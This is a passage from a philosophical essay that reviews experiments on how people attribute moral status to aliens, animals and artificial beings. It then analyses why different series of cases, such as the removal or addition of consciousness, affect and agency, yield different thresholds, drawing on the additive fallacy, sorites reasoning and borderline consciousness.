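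The researchers preregistered Experiment 3, which repeated Experiment 2 with 390 new participants in three chains of 130. The balance point was reliably above 10 for every feature except hiding and the number of limbs. In both Experiments 2 and 3, the features that raised consciousness ratings more also raised the balance point more. Across the six features unrelated to selfhood, the correlation was 0.99 in both experiments. With the mirror and hiding included, it fell to 0.73 in Experiment 2 and 0.69 in Experiment 3.

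Mazor and colleagues contrast this with the tradition since Kant that bases moral worth on self-awareness. Tooley's version is largely unaffected, because an alien that ignores a mark on its forehead may still have a concept of itself as something that continues through time. Hiding is also a poor test of how much people value self-awareness, because it can look like shame or deceit, and an alien that seems deceitful may lose as much sympathy as it gains by seeming self-aware.

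The strong effect of eyesight is harder to interpret. Participants may have thought that a richer visual experience makes a life matter more. They may also have read "unable to tell the difference between very similar objects" as a sign of a generally duller mind. Or they may have supposed, as with the person and the rabbit, that aliens with better sight had more to lose by dying. A version in which the fire causes every alien the same brief pain would remove some of this doubt.

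### Red blood

In all three experiments, people who saved the aliens with human-like biology also tended to rate those aliens as more conscious. People who saved the other group did not clearly rate either group as more conscious. Perhaps participants treated red blood or familiar DNA as a sign of consciousness and saved those aliens for that reason. Some other belief, such as a religious one, could instead have influenced both answers. Or participants may have adjusted their ratings to fit the choice they had just made.

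Mazor and colleagues tested the first explanation with 502 more people, who read about three species that differ only in the colour of their blood. A fire traps eleven green-blooded aliens, ten yellow-blooded and ten red-blooded. Anyone who wants to save as many as possible will pick the green group, so a choice between the other two should reveal a preference about blood colour. Half of the participants also read that the three species are equally conscious and experience the world in exactly the same way, while the other half read only that the three species' blood has the same temperature.

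If people favoured red blood because it suggests consciousness, the first half, who knew the aliens were equally conscious, should have favoured it less. But 29 of 251 saved the red-blooded aliens in that half and 23 of 251 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 33 people in the first half who didn't choose the green group, 29 chose red over yellow. The researchers say in their abstract that beliefs about consciousness partly explain why biological likeness matters to people, but this experiment found no evidence of that. The experiment also suggests that few people care much about blood, since 445 of the 502 saved the eleven green-blooded aliens.

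*The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions* (Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik, 2026) tests whether people think consciousness is required for moral status, which none of the work above does. It surveyed 1,493 people using direct questions, moral dilemmas and ratings of many entities. Participants strongly associated consciousness with moral status, but they gave moral status to some entities they didn't consider conscious and denied it to some they did. So neither half of consciousness sentientism is simply common sense. The answers also fell into distinct profiles, which the researchers could partly predict from people's backgrounds.

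### Smart aliens and smart pigs

Mazor and colleagues borrowed the idea of using aliens from *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (Piazza and Loughnan, 2016). In its first study, 59 Americans read about trablans, an alien species that lives in groups and eats plants. Half read that trablans use tools, solve problems and memorise patterns to get food. The rest read that trablans can't do any of this and often fail to learn even simple rules. In both versions, a scientist who already has enough food then proposes hunting and eating them.

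When the trablans were intelligent, 93.5% of participants voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7% when they weren't. Their average ratings on a 7-point scale of moral standing were 5.2 and 3.7, respectively. These averages were 0.84 standard deviations apart (d = 0.84), and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Intelligence mattered just as clearly in a follow-up study that varied how badly the scientists needed food.

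However, the study doesn't show that people value intelligence for its own sake. Piazza and Loughnan note that people who credit an animal with intelligence usually credit it with feelings as well, and the description didn't specify what the trablans could feel. Some participants may have protected the clever trablans because they assumed that clever animals suffer more. Most participants voted to spare even the stupid trablans.

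The second study used the same descriptions for trablans, tapirs and pigs, with 143 British participants who ate pork. Moral standing now ran from 0 to 100:

| Animal | High intelligence | Low intelligence | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trablans | 77 | 54 | 1.06 |
| Tapirs | 78 | 62 | 0.71 |
| Pigs | 53 | 44 | 0.38 |

The effect for pigs wasn't statistically significant, and Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people disregard intelligence in animals they eat. This study alone is weak support for that, because the three effects didn't differ significantly.

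Their third study is better evidence. It asked 117 pork eaters either how they felt about eating pigs or how a man called John, who loves bacon, would feel. Learning that pigs are smarter than dogs, rather than the reverse, raised the score by 30 points when people answered for John and by only 9 when they answered for themselves, and this time the difference between the two effects was significant. So people seem to think that a pig's intelligence should trouble someone who eats pigs, but it troubles them much less. They could also just be bad at predicting how John would feel, and he might care as little as they do.

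### Children, adults and two boats

In experiments with real species, participants' existing beliefs about those species can affect their answers. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats. Participants could save the passengers of one boat or say that they couldn't decide.

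With one person in one boat and one dog in the other, 85% of adults saved the person and 8% saved the dog. Among children, 35% saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When there were a hundred dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults saved the person. Children favoured one person over one pig by 57% to 18%, but most would save ten pigs over one person. On a scale that combined all the choices and ran from about −15 (always saving animals) to 15 (always saving humans), children averaged 0.2 when the animals were dogs, and adults averaged 9.9.

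Children and adults both rated humans as smarter than dogs and dogs as smarter than pigs, and they agreed about how much each can feel. So different beliefs about intelligence or feeling can't explain why they chose so differently. To check that the children weren't just expressing a fondness for dogs, Wilks and colleagues asked 61 other children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as large as before. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) later found a similar difference in Poland.

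### Humans and monkeys with equal minds

The boat scenarios don't show whether adults favour humans for their species or for their minds. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Humans first*, which reports six studies with 2,217 participants. Most adults chose a human over a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities and an equal capacity to feel, and the preference persisted even when the chimpanzee was clearly more intelligent. The argument from marginal cases relies on this comparison, and most people reject its conclusion that beings with equal minds should get equal protection.

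*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment with 64 adults and 58 children in the United States, and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. In its story, magical snow long ago made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. The clever ones can speak, solve hard puzzles and plan ahead, and the others can't. All of them feel pain and emotion equally and can survive on their own.

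The table shows the first option's lead over the second, in percentage points. A negative number means more people saved the second.

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | 77 | −12 | 71 | 27 |
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | 62 | 14 | 60 | 18 |
| Less smart person or equally limited monkey | 58 | −3 | 56 | 22 |
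| Less smart person or smart monkey | 16 | −5 | 16 | −19 |
| Smart person or less smart person | 50 | 0 | 37 | 31 |

In the second and third rows, the minds are equal and only the species differs. Adults in both countries favoured the person by about 60 points, and children favoured the person much less. The effect sizes for the difference between adults and children were 0.74 and 0.84 in the United States and 0.55 and 0.43 in Spain.

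Intelligence also mattered to adults, who preferred a smart person to a less smart one even though both were equally able to feel. When the monkey was smarter than the human, the human's lead shrank to 16 points, so a large difference in intelligence nearly cancelled the preference for humans. *Humans first* had found that intelligence counts for more in animals than in humans, but the newer experiment found no clear sign of this.

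The Spanish participants also chose between one individual and five. Adults who had preferred the smart person to the less smart one saved five less smart people over one smart person. They were evenly split between one less smart person and five equally limited monkeys, and they slightly preferred five smart monkeys to one smart person. These adults gave the human extra but not unlimited weight. The adults who would let a hundred dogs drown to save one person seem much more partial to humans, but nobody had told them that dogs think and feel as much as people do.

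People can prefer the human without believing that the human has a higher moral status. Many participants in *Humans first* thought that every individual should put its own species first, so a chimpanzee should presumably save the chimpanzee. This resembles Scanlon's idea of a relationship that gives only humans a reason to save the human. Somebody who holds that view could let the Martian decide by tossing a coin. Other participants thought humans were more valuable in an absolute sense, which would give the Martian a reason to save the human too.

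Participants may also have doubted the story, since an adult who has always thought monkeys have simpler feelings may not fully accept that these monkeys feel as much as people. Participants were not told how long each would live or who would grieve, and may have filled in those details differently for the person and the monkey.

### Which machines people would protect

Testing many features is faster when an experiment varies several at once. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) did this with a conjoint experiment, a method from market research. The researchers showed 1,163 Americans thirteen pairs of artificial beings and asked which being in each pair would be more wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of eleven features, set at random levels such as "not at all" or "to a great extent". Because the levels were random, the researchers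 could work out how much each one changed a being's chance of being chosen, averaged over its other features.

The changes below, in percentage points, compare a great extent with none at all, or a human-like body with no body:

| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a human-like body | 16 |
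| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Uses human language | 11 |
| Acts without human control | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |

A robot-like body added only 7 points. Raising intelligence from "somewhat" to "a great extent" added 8, but this isn't comparable with the other effects because every being had at least some intelligence. Beings built for companionship did 8 to 12 points better than those built for business, entertainment or experiments.

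Ladak and colleagues described what the machines do, not what they feel, because some people believe that no machine can feel anything. The experiment can't show whether a participant who chose the being that expresses emotions thought it had them or just found it unpleasant to harm something that cries.

The top result raises a different problem, because acting on moral judgments may make a being good, and people may think it worse to harm someone good. But few philosophers would say that a kind person has a higher moral status than a selfish one, and infants make no moral judgments. Shepherd's artificial companion had the same complication, since the companion's aims were admirable. The result for human-like bodies is easier to interpret, because the effect of 16 points is far larger than any effect appearance had for the aliens. However, those aliens were all living animals with eyes and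 limbs, whereas some of the machines had no body.

### Whether the common judgment is right

Philosophers often say that an intuition is common. Experiments can check this, and they can also find influences on people's intuitions that people don't notice. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether findings about the sources of common intuitions might debunk them by giving people a reason to stop trusting them.

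A debunking argument claims that some factor influences a judgment and that this factor is morally irrelevant. An experiment can support the first premise but can't show the second. Almost everyone grants that the colour of an alien's blood is irrelevant, so the preference for red blood looks like a mistake. But Singer and Bernard Williams disagree about whether species is irrelevant. Singer can read the monkey experiments as measuring a prejudice, while a follower of Williams can read them as showing that most adults understand something true about humanity.

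The difference between children and adults is open to the same two readings. Adults may have absorbed an excuse for eating pigs, or six-year-olds may not yet grasp what a person loses by dying. Wilks and colleagues suggest that the strong preference for humans may be socially acquired, perhaps as young people learn how their society uses animals. That would make the preference less likely to be inborn, but it wouldn't show that the preference is mistaken, since people also learn from others that slavery is wrong.

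For someone who shares Muehlhauser's view, the answers are data about what people would value after more thought, but the participants had little time to think. The blood experiment took about two and a half minutes, and the thirteen pairs of machines typically took under nine minutes. It would be useful to know how many people kept their answers after hearing the arguments on both sides and waiting a few weeks. Experts might not do much better without such checks. Mazor warns in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* (2026) that theories of consciousness are often untestable, which puts the field at risk of producing theories that reaffirm existing social practices.

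Most of these experiments also ask which of two beings matters more, and people can answer that even if they think both have full moral status or neither has any. To look for a threshold, researchers could compare a very simple alien with something that nobody thinks has moral status, such as a stack of plates, and add capacities to the alien one at a time. If a participant saves the plates until the alien can feel pain and saves the alien from then on, that person's threshold is probably the capacity to feel pain.

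## Why different series of cases give different thresholds

Suppose one participant in the experiment with the alien and the stack of plates starts saving the alien when it becomes able to feel pain. Another participant, who sees the same capacities in a different order, starts saving it when it acquires goals. The two could give the same verdict on every possible alien even though they seem to disagree about moral status, because which capacity changes a participant's verdict depends on the capacities the alien already has.

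### One rule and three thresholds

Under one hypothetical rule, for example, a being has moral status if and only if it is conscious and also has affect or agency. A conscious being that lacks either affect or agency then needs the other to have moral status.

Affect is a kind of experience, so only a conscious being can have it. We can replace affect with valuation, a process that marks what happens to a being as good or bad for it, to get three features that can occur in any combination. A machine that isn't conscious could have valuation. Suppose that valuation always feels good or bad to a conscious being, so that a conscious being has affect if and only if it has valuation. The rule then gives the same verdicts as before.

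Anna, Ben and Clara all accept this rule and apply it without mistakes. Each starts with a being that has all three features.

- Anna removes valuation, which leaves a conscious agent that still has moral status. Then she removes agency, and the status disappears.
- Ben removes agency, which leaves a conscious being with feelings, so its status survives. It disappears when he removes valuation.
- Clara removes consciousness, and the status disappears at once.

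If each of them reports the step at which moral status disappeared, Anna will name agency, Ben affect and Clara consciousness. There are six possible orders of removal:

| Order of removal | Status disappears with |
|---|---|
| Valuation, agency, consciousness (Anna) | Agency |
| Agency, valuation, consciousness (Ben) | Valuation |
| Consciousness, valuation, agency (Clara) | Consciousness |
| Consciousness, agency, valuation | Consciousness |
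| Valuation, consciousness, agency | Consciousness |
| Agency, consciousness, valuation | Consciousness |

Consciousness is the threshold in four of the six orders because the rule always requires it, while either affect or agency can meet the rule's other requirement. Anna would be wrong to conclude that moral status requires agency, because after Ben's first step the being in his series has moral status without agency.

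The result also holds if we keep affect instead of replacing it with valuation. We then have to remove affect before consciousness, so only three orders of removal are possible. Each of the three features is the threshold in one of them.

Adding features has the same effect. If we start with a being that has none of them and make it conscious first, it still has no moral status, and whichever feature we add next will seem to be the threshold. If we add valuation or agency first, the being has no moral status until we add consciousness, so consciousness will seem to be the threshold.

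### A series and its reverse

Anna's series contains four beings: one with consciousness, agency and valuation, one with only consciousness and agency, one with only consciousness, and one with none of these features. Someone who starts with the last being and adds consciousness, then agency, then valuation gets the same four beings in reverse order. Each being has the same moral status in either order, so a consistent judge must find the same threshold in both directions.

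When a top-down test and a bottom-up test disagree, either the two series pass through different beings or someone judged the same being differently. The direction alone can't explain the disagreement. Two beings count as the same here only if they match in every respect that matters, which may include their pasts. If history matters, an injured Superchimp and a chimpanzee that never had the Superchimp's abilities are different beings, even if their minds are now alike.

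We can use this to identify real disagreements. Someone might judge that a zombie lacks moral status because it isn't conscious, and that a blob experiencing only brightness lacks it because it has no affect. These judgments imply different thresholds, but both fit Anna's rule and they don't conflict. Smithies and Chalmers really do disagree, because Smithies's thinking blob and Chalmers's pure thinker are so similar that the two philosophers' different verdicts must come from the philosophers themselves rather than the cases.

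A single series also leaves much of the rule unknown. Three features give eight combinations, and Anna's series includes only four. Suppose we know her four verdicts but not her rule, and we assume that adding a feature never takes moral status away. Twenty rules satisfy that assumption, counting the two on which everything or nothing has moral status, and eight of them fit her verdicts. Agency is enough by itself on one of these eight rules, and any two of the three features are enough on another, so her series can't show whether moral status requires consciousness.

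Verdicts on four beings would be enough to locate the threshold. The first is an unconscious being with both valuation and agency. If it has no moral status, neither does any unconscious being with fewer features. The other three are a being that is only conscious, a conscious being with valuation but not agency, and a conscious being with agency but not valuation. Three of the four have exactly two features, but a series that removes one feature at a time contains only one such being, so no single series can include all four.

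The problem grows quickly as the list of features gets longer. Ten features give 1,024 combinations and more than three and a half million orders, but each series includes only eleven beings. Covering every combination would take at least 252 series, because there are 252 ways to have exactly five of the ten features and each series includes only one of them.

### The additive fallacy

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in writing about killing and letting die. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels judged that Smith behaves no worse than Jones and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

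Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that this inference assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thought this assumption depends on another, that each factor adds or subtracts its own separate amount and the act's moral quality is the total.

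He objected that one could describe another pair of cases that differ only in the same way, but in which killing seems far worse. If Rachels's inference were valid, the same kind of inference from this pair would prove the opposite. He also asked why the factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

Comparisons between beings face the same objection. On Anna's rule, adding agency has these effects:

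| What the being already has | Without agency | With agency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No moral status | No moral status |
| Valuation | No moral status | No moral status |
| Consciousness | No moral status | Moral status |
| Consciousness and valuation | Moral status | Moral status |

Agency makes a difference in only one of the four pairs, the one in which both beings are conscious but have no feelings. A philosopher who compared two zombies, or two happy animals, would correctly find that agency adds nothing in that pair.

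Shepherd thinks it is ad hoc to say that agency matters only in a conscious being. Kagan's argument shows that this view is coherent, so it can't be dismissed just because a zombie has agency too. But anyone who holds it still has to explain why agency needs consciousness to matter.

### Pairs that differ in more than one way

The argument from Rachels's cases also assumes that the only difference between them is that one is a killing and the other a letting die. Scott Hill denies this, because Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, while Smith had no opportunity to merely let him die. Thought experiments about moral status often have the same weakness. For example, if Smithies is right about desire, removing affect from a human also removes every desire.

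Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent, even if most people see no difference. If killing one of them would bring the boy back to life, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. If she is right, people who compare the men directly can miss a difference that they would notice when asked another question. Two beings might likewise seem equal when the question is whether to dissect them out of curiosity, but unequal when the dissection would cure a disease.

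Warren Quinn offers a reason why this could happen. He thinks that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. He compares this to breaking into a house, which the police need less justification to do than other people, even though an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. If some feature of a being works this way, it raises the justification needed for harming the being without making a pointless harm any worse. Test cases in which the harm is pointless, or nearly so, would then not reveal its effect.

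### Organic unities and changing contexts

In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and he called the exceptions organic unities. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

Brown also discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. He gives these four illustrative values:

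| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the top row and subtracts 2 in the bottom row, so it has no fixed value. If we looked only at virtuous people, we would conclude that happiness always makes things better.

Brown nevertheless argues that these values are compatible with additivity if we choose the parts carefully. His method assigns a value to each of four statements about a person:

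- not both virtuous and happy: −2
- not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- not both vicious and unhappy: 2
- not both vicious and happy: 4

The last three are true of a happy, virtuous person, and their values add up to 6. The first three are true of a happy, vicious person, and their values add up to 0. The same calculation works for the other two people, and Brown shows that it works whatever values we put in the table.

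This preserves additivity, but it doesn't show what one feature contributes, because happiness is no longer one of the parts. Brown concludes that in such cases the values of the parts have no practical importance, since no part can occur alone. A person can't be "not both virtuous and happy" without being one of the other three kinds of person. The same applies to moral status, because we have to decide how to treat whole beings, never agency by itself.

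Schwarz also defends additivity in *Is value additive?*, claiming that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. One way to defend such a claim is to make the features more specific. On Anna's rule, for example, agency matters only in some cases, but conscious agency is always enough for moral status. Finding out which specific features matter still requires testing combinations.

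Kamm defends the Principle of Contextual Interaction, on which a property can have different effects in different contexts. She discusses some examples in a conversation with Voorhoeve (2009), published as *Frances Kamm*. A doctor and a janitor both need an organ, and the doctor would go on to save five other people. Kamm thinks this doesn't entitle the doctor to priority.

In Kamm's other case, she has several organs to distribute but is too weak to cross a river. Two people on her side need one of the organs, and five people on the far side need the rest. Only one of the two would be strong enough after the transplant to carry the other organs across. Kamm thinks it is permissible to favor that person, who is useful to others who need the organs she is distributing, whereas the people the doctor would save need something else. Someone who considered only the doctor's case might have concluded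 that usefulness to others never counts.

### When one comparison is enough

Comparisons of two beings are still useful. If two beings really differ in only one feature and only one of them has moral status, that feature matters in at least one context. A comparison that shows no difference in moral status is weaker evidence, because the feature might matter in another context.

A single verdict settles more cases if adding a feature never lowers moral status. On that assumption, if a conscious agent without feelings has moral status, so does one with feelings, and the second case needs no separate test. The assumption seems reasonable for consciousness, affect and agency, since it is hard to see how gaining any of them could stop a being from mattering. It is less safe for judgments about whom to save, because some features make a being less likeable. Hiding after stealing food was evidence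 of the aliens' self-awareness, but it gave them no advantage in these judgments.

Testing a feature in many different beings, as Ladak and colleagues did with machines, is better still, but averaging the results can hide how features combine. If we picked beings at random from the eight in the example, agency would raise the chance of moral status by 25 percentage points and consciousness by 75. These averages don't show that agency determines moral status in one kind of being and has no effect in the rest. The researchers would also have to report how each feature's effect depends on the others.

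### Steps that seem too small to matter

Other series change a single feature by tiny amounts. Suppose that a thousand units of affect separate an ordinary person from a being that feels nothing, and that one unit never makes the difference between having moral status and lacking it. The person has moral status, so someone with 999 units has it, and so does someone with 998. After a thousand steps, we conclude that the being with no affect has moral status.

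An affective sentientist can run the argument in reverse. The being with no affect has no moral status, so a being with one unit has none, and after a thousand such steps the ordinary person has none either. Both arguments assume that one unit of affect never changes whether a being has moral status. That premise would prove both that the unfeeling being has moral status and that the ordinary person lacks it, so neither side can rely on it.

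This is a version of the ancient sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves a single grain, which isn't a heap.

The paradox limits what anyone can conclude from small differences. Chalmers's argument about humans with a very narrow range of affect must include the claim that the particular difference between them and Vulcans is unimportant, not just that it is small. Likewise, someone who has said no to each version of the Hero can't keep saying no just because each new version adds little.

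What is wrong with the premise depends on what kind of boundary there is:

- If the boundary is sharp, one step takes a being from no moral status to some. It may look just like the other steps, and we may have no way of finding it.
- If the boundary is vague, borderline beings lie between the clear cases. No single step leads from a clear moral patient to a being that clearly isn't one, but many steps together do.
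- If moral status comes in degrees, each step can matter slightly. The person with 999 units has a little less status than the person with 1,000, and the small losses add up.

The vague view and the graded view are easy to confuse. If a shrimp has a hundredth of a human's moral status, as the graded view allows, then it definitely has some moral status, and there is a definite answer to how much. If the shrimp is a borderline case, as the vague view allows, there may be no fact about whether it matters at all. The two views can be combined, for instance if moral status rises gradually but the point where it first exceeds zero is vague.

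### Whether consciousness has a sharp boundary

If moral status depends on consciousness, a vague boundary for consciousness will usually make the boundary of moral status vague too. Muehlhauser expects no clear line between conscious and unconscious beings, and thinks the boundary is also fuzzy within individuals. If so, there may be no exact moment when a patient waking from an anaesthetic becomes conscious, just as there may be no exact point in a series of animals where consciousness begins.

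The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for a similar conclusion in *Borderline Consciousness* (2023). He says there are four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line somewhere along what looks like a continuum, or some cases are indeterminate. He rejects the first three and accepts the last.

Many people find borderline consciousness inconceivable. They think there either is or isn't something it is like to be a snail, and that even the faintest experience is still an experience. Schwitzgebel replies that this objection sets the wrong standard for conceiving of a borderline case. If we try to imagine a borderline state from the inside, we imagine having some experience, which is already a clear case of consciousness. We should therefore expect to fail to imagine borderline cases even if they exist.

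This reply removes an objection but doesn't show that borderline cases exist. The argument that they do depends on how implausible a sharp line is. Brains change gradually as animals evolve and fetuses develop, but a gradual change can have a sudden effect, as when water cools steadily and then freezes. Someone who expects consciousness to begin this way will find a sharp line much less implausible than Schwitzgebel does.

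Whether the boundary of moral status is sharp or vague affects how we should interpret differences between series. If it is sharp and two people place it at different points, at least one of them is wrong. If it is vague, both points may fall within the borderline range. Someone who has to answer yes or no for each being must switch answers somewhere in that range, and nothing about the beings determines where, so the two people may not really disagree.

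### When the order changes the answer

The argument that a series and its reverse must agree applies to consistent judges, and people aren't always consistent. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave pairs of moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one kind of pair, a person saves several lives either by diverting a threat so that it kills someone else or by using someone's body to stop it. The order influenced the judgments of all three groups to a similar extent, and it also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

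In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to wait and think about different versions of the scenario before answering. This didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than others.

The scenarios were about killing and saving, so the results don't show how large an order effect would be in judgments about moral status. But the philosophers knew this kind of case well, and there is no obvious reason to expect steadier judgments about blobs and zombies.

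Experiments with colours are closer to a series of small steps. In *Unruly Words* (2014), the philosopher Diana Raffman describes work she did with two vision scientists in which people named the colours in a series running from blue to green. When people who had switched from "blue" to "green" went back along the series, they kept saying "green" for some patches they had just called blue. Raffman doesn't consider this a mistake, because she thinks competent speakers may classify a borderline patch either way.

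Paul Égré and colleagues found the opposite in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013). In their experiments, people gave up their initial colour name earlier than expected.

The two patterns would shift thresholds of moral status in opposite directions. Imagine a hundred versions of a creature, numbered from the simplest to the most human. Someone who tends to stick with an answer might start at version 100 and keep saying that the creature matters until they reach version 30. If they then started at version 1, they might keep saying that it doesn't matter until they reach version 60. Their top-down threshold would be 30 and their bottom-up threshold 60. Someone who tends to switch early might instead have a top-down threshold of 60 and a bottom-up threshold of 30. Either way, the same person would give both answers about the versions between 30 and 60.

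A gap of this kind might mark the borderline range, or it might come from a habit of answering unrelated to the creatures. Researchers could have one group judge the series upwards, another judge it downwards, and each person in a third group judge a single version without seeing the rest. If the third group agreed about version 45, it probably isn't a borderline case, and the split between the first two groups would come from the order. If the third group were also divided, version 45 might be a real borderline case, or people might have different standards.

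## How the human starting point biases the tests

Judging a series in both directions can expose inconsistent answers, but a consistent judge could still have a bias that affects every case. Almost all the cases so far start from a human mind or build toward one. This risks anthropocentric bias, which means treating the human form of a capacity as the standard without a reason.

### Features that occur together

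Because consciousness, feelings, goals and a living body occur together in ordinary adults, we can learn very little from their moral status about which feature is responsible. Feelings are a kind of conscious experience, so the four features allow only twelve combinations. If adding a feature never takes moral status away, there are fifty possible rules about which combinations have it, including the rules that everything has it and that nothing does. If we judge that a human matters and a cup does not, we rule out only those two. If we also judge that a plant doesn't matter, and assume it has a living body but none of the other features, we rule out nine more. The remaining 39 include both kinds of sentientism. Considering a dog as well doesn't help, because it very probably has the same four features as a human.

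Statisticians face the same problem when two variables always rise and fall together. Suppose consciousness and agency each contribute a fixed amount to moral status, and the total for a human is 10. The amounts could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Studying more humans wouldn't help us find out which, so we would need a being with only one of the features.

Philosophers can imagine a Vulcan, a being with goals but no feelings, but imagining one doesn't provide new data about moral status. Readers who judge the case learned whom to care about from humans and animals that had both goals and feelings. They may be extending a habit formed on those cases to one where it doesn't apply.

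### Analytical drift

Kammerer thinks we should probably rule out views on which agency or desires would be enough to make an AI system matter morally, even without consciousness. He attributes these views to a mistake he calls "analytical drift". Researchers who have taken up the idea as "analytic drift" describe it more generally as finding a feature that roughly tracks human wellbeing, then mistaking that approximation for what moral status consists in.

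Desire shows how this could happen. A human life usually goes better when the person gets what they want, so satisfied desires are a fair guide to human wellbeing. A philosopher might then define desire by what it does, as a state that moves a being toward some outcome. That definition works well for people, but it may also cover the Worm in Muehlhauser's puzzle game, which moves toward the Hero. The philosopher would then have to say that the Worm's life can go well or badly.

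Kammerer directs the charge at agency and desire, but it could apply to any single feature. Human pain feels bad, and the person also wants it to stop, fears its return and can't concentrate on anything else. A philosopher who concludes that only the feeling matters might be making the same mistake.

Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* (2022) recommends basing animal ethics on something other than consciousness, and its main example is desire. Kammerer could say that an animal's desires come with much of what accompanies human desires, whereas an AI system's might not, but that would mean desire alone isn't what matters.

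### The specificity problem

A similar difficulty arises in testing for a single feature, such as consciousness. In *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), Henry Shevlin points out that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to animals and machines because they are unlikely to have exactly the human architecture. He calls this the specificity problem.

Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a central store of information shared between specialised parts. In humans, this store works together with planning, memory of past events and a sense of self. The theory may exclude most animals if consciousness also requires all of these abilities, but it may include an office computer whose programs share a clipboard if consciousness requires none of them. Humans normally have them all, so studying humans doesn't tell us which ones are necessary.

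Global workspace theory treats the human workspace as a bottleneck, where a piece of information either gets in and spreads widely or stays out. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, a mechanism called attention makes many pieces of information available at once. Anyone looking for a workspace in a transformer must first decide whether the bottleneck is essential to consciousness or just a fact about human brains.

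More research might answer that, but some philosophers think there may be no answer. Jonathan Birch (2022) considers type-B materialism, which says that consciousness is a physical property but we can't discover this just by analysing the concept. Human consciousness occurs with both a neural property distinctive to mammals and a functional property that many more animals share. Birch argues that if type-B materialism is true, the word "consciousness" doesn't clearly refer to one rather than the other. Birds, fish, insects and octopuses would then have indeterminate moral status.

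Kammerer reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the fact that people identify consciousness by introspection. When they do, some physical process occurs in their brains. An octopus will have processes that resemble this one in some respects and differ in others. He thinks that judging them similar enough to count as consciousness will sometimes be a decision about how to use the word. Someone who thinks consciousness is more than a physical process can reject both arguments and say there is always a fact about whether the octopus is conscious.

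### What removal leaves in place

In a top-down test, whatever remains still looks like a person. A zombie complains of toothache, a Vulcan has a career in science, and Kagan's robots have mothers who plead for them. If readers respond to these familiar details, the being will seem to matter whichever feature the author removes, and they will conclude too easily that the feature wasn't necessary. Carruthers's illusion has the opposite effect, since people who can't imagine an unfelt harm from the inside may decide that there is no harm.

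Removing features also can't produce a mind with features that humans lack. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine a "fission-fusion monster", an AI with human-level abilities that can divide and merge at will. On 1 November it splits into a million beings, each with its memories and values, and each applies for unemployment benefits. They all vote on 2 November and merge back into one being on 3 November. That being has a million benefit payments, and its candidate has won the election.

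Nobody would arrive at this case by removing features from a human mind. It also challenges the assumption, made in every threshold test, that we know how many beings we are judging. Chalmers raises a related question about which candidate for moral status is present when someone talks to a language model. It could be the model, the hardware running it or the particular conversation. With a human there is normally one obvious candidate, so this question never comes up in top-down tests.

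### Where the added features come from

Bottom-up tests start further from humans, but people still choose what to add. Muehlhauser gave the Hero nociceptors, a health meter and a brain, all of which have counterparts in humans and other animals, but not the ability to merge with another Hero and keep both sets of memories. If some feature with no human counterpart were enough for moral status, a series like his would miss it. It's hard to say how anyone would notice that such a feature mattered. This limits what the series can show, but it isn't evidence that such a feature exists.

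Comparative psychologists have had a similar argument about animals. Frans de Waal and Pier Francesco Ferrari, in *Towards a Bottom-up Perspective on Animal and Human Cognition* (2010), criticise what they call top-down research, in which scientists start with impressive abilities such as language, culture or planning and ask which animals have them. They prefer a bottom-up approach that studies the simpler capacities underlying these abilities, which many species may share. For example, instead of asking whether fish have a self, a researcher could ask whether a fish can distinguish currents it causes from currents caused by others.

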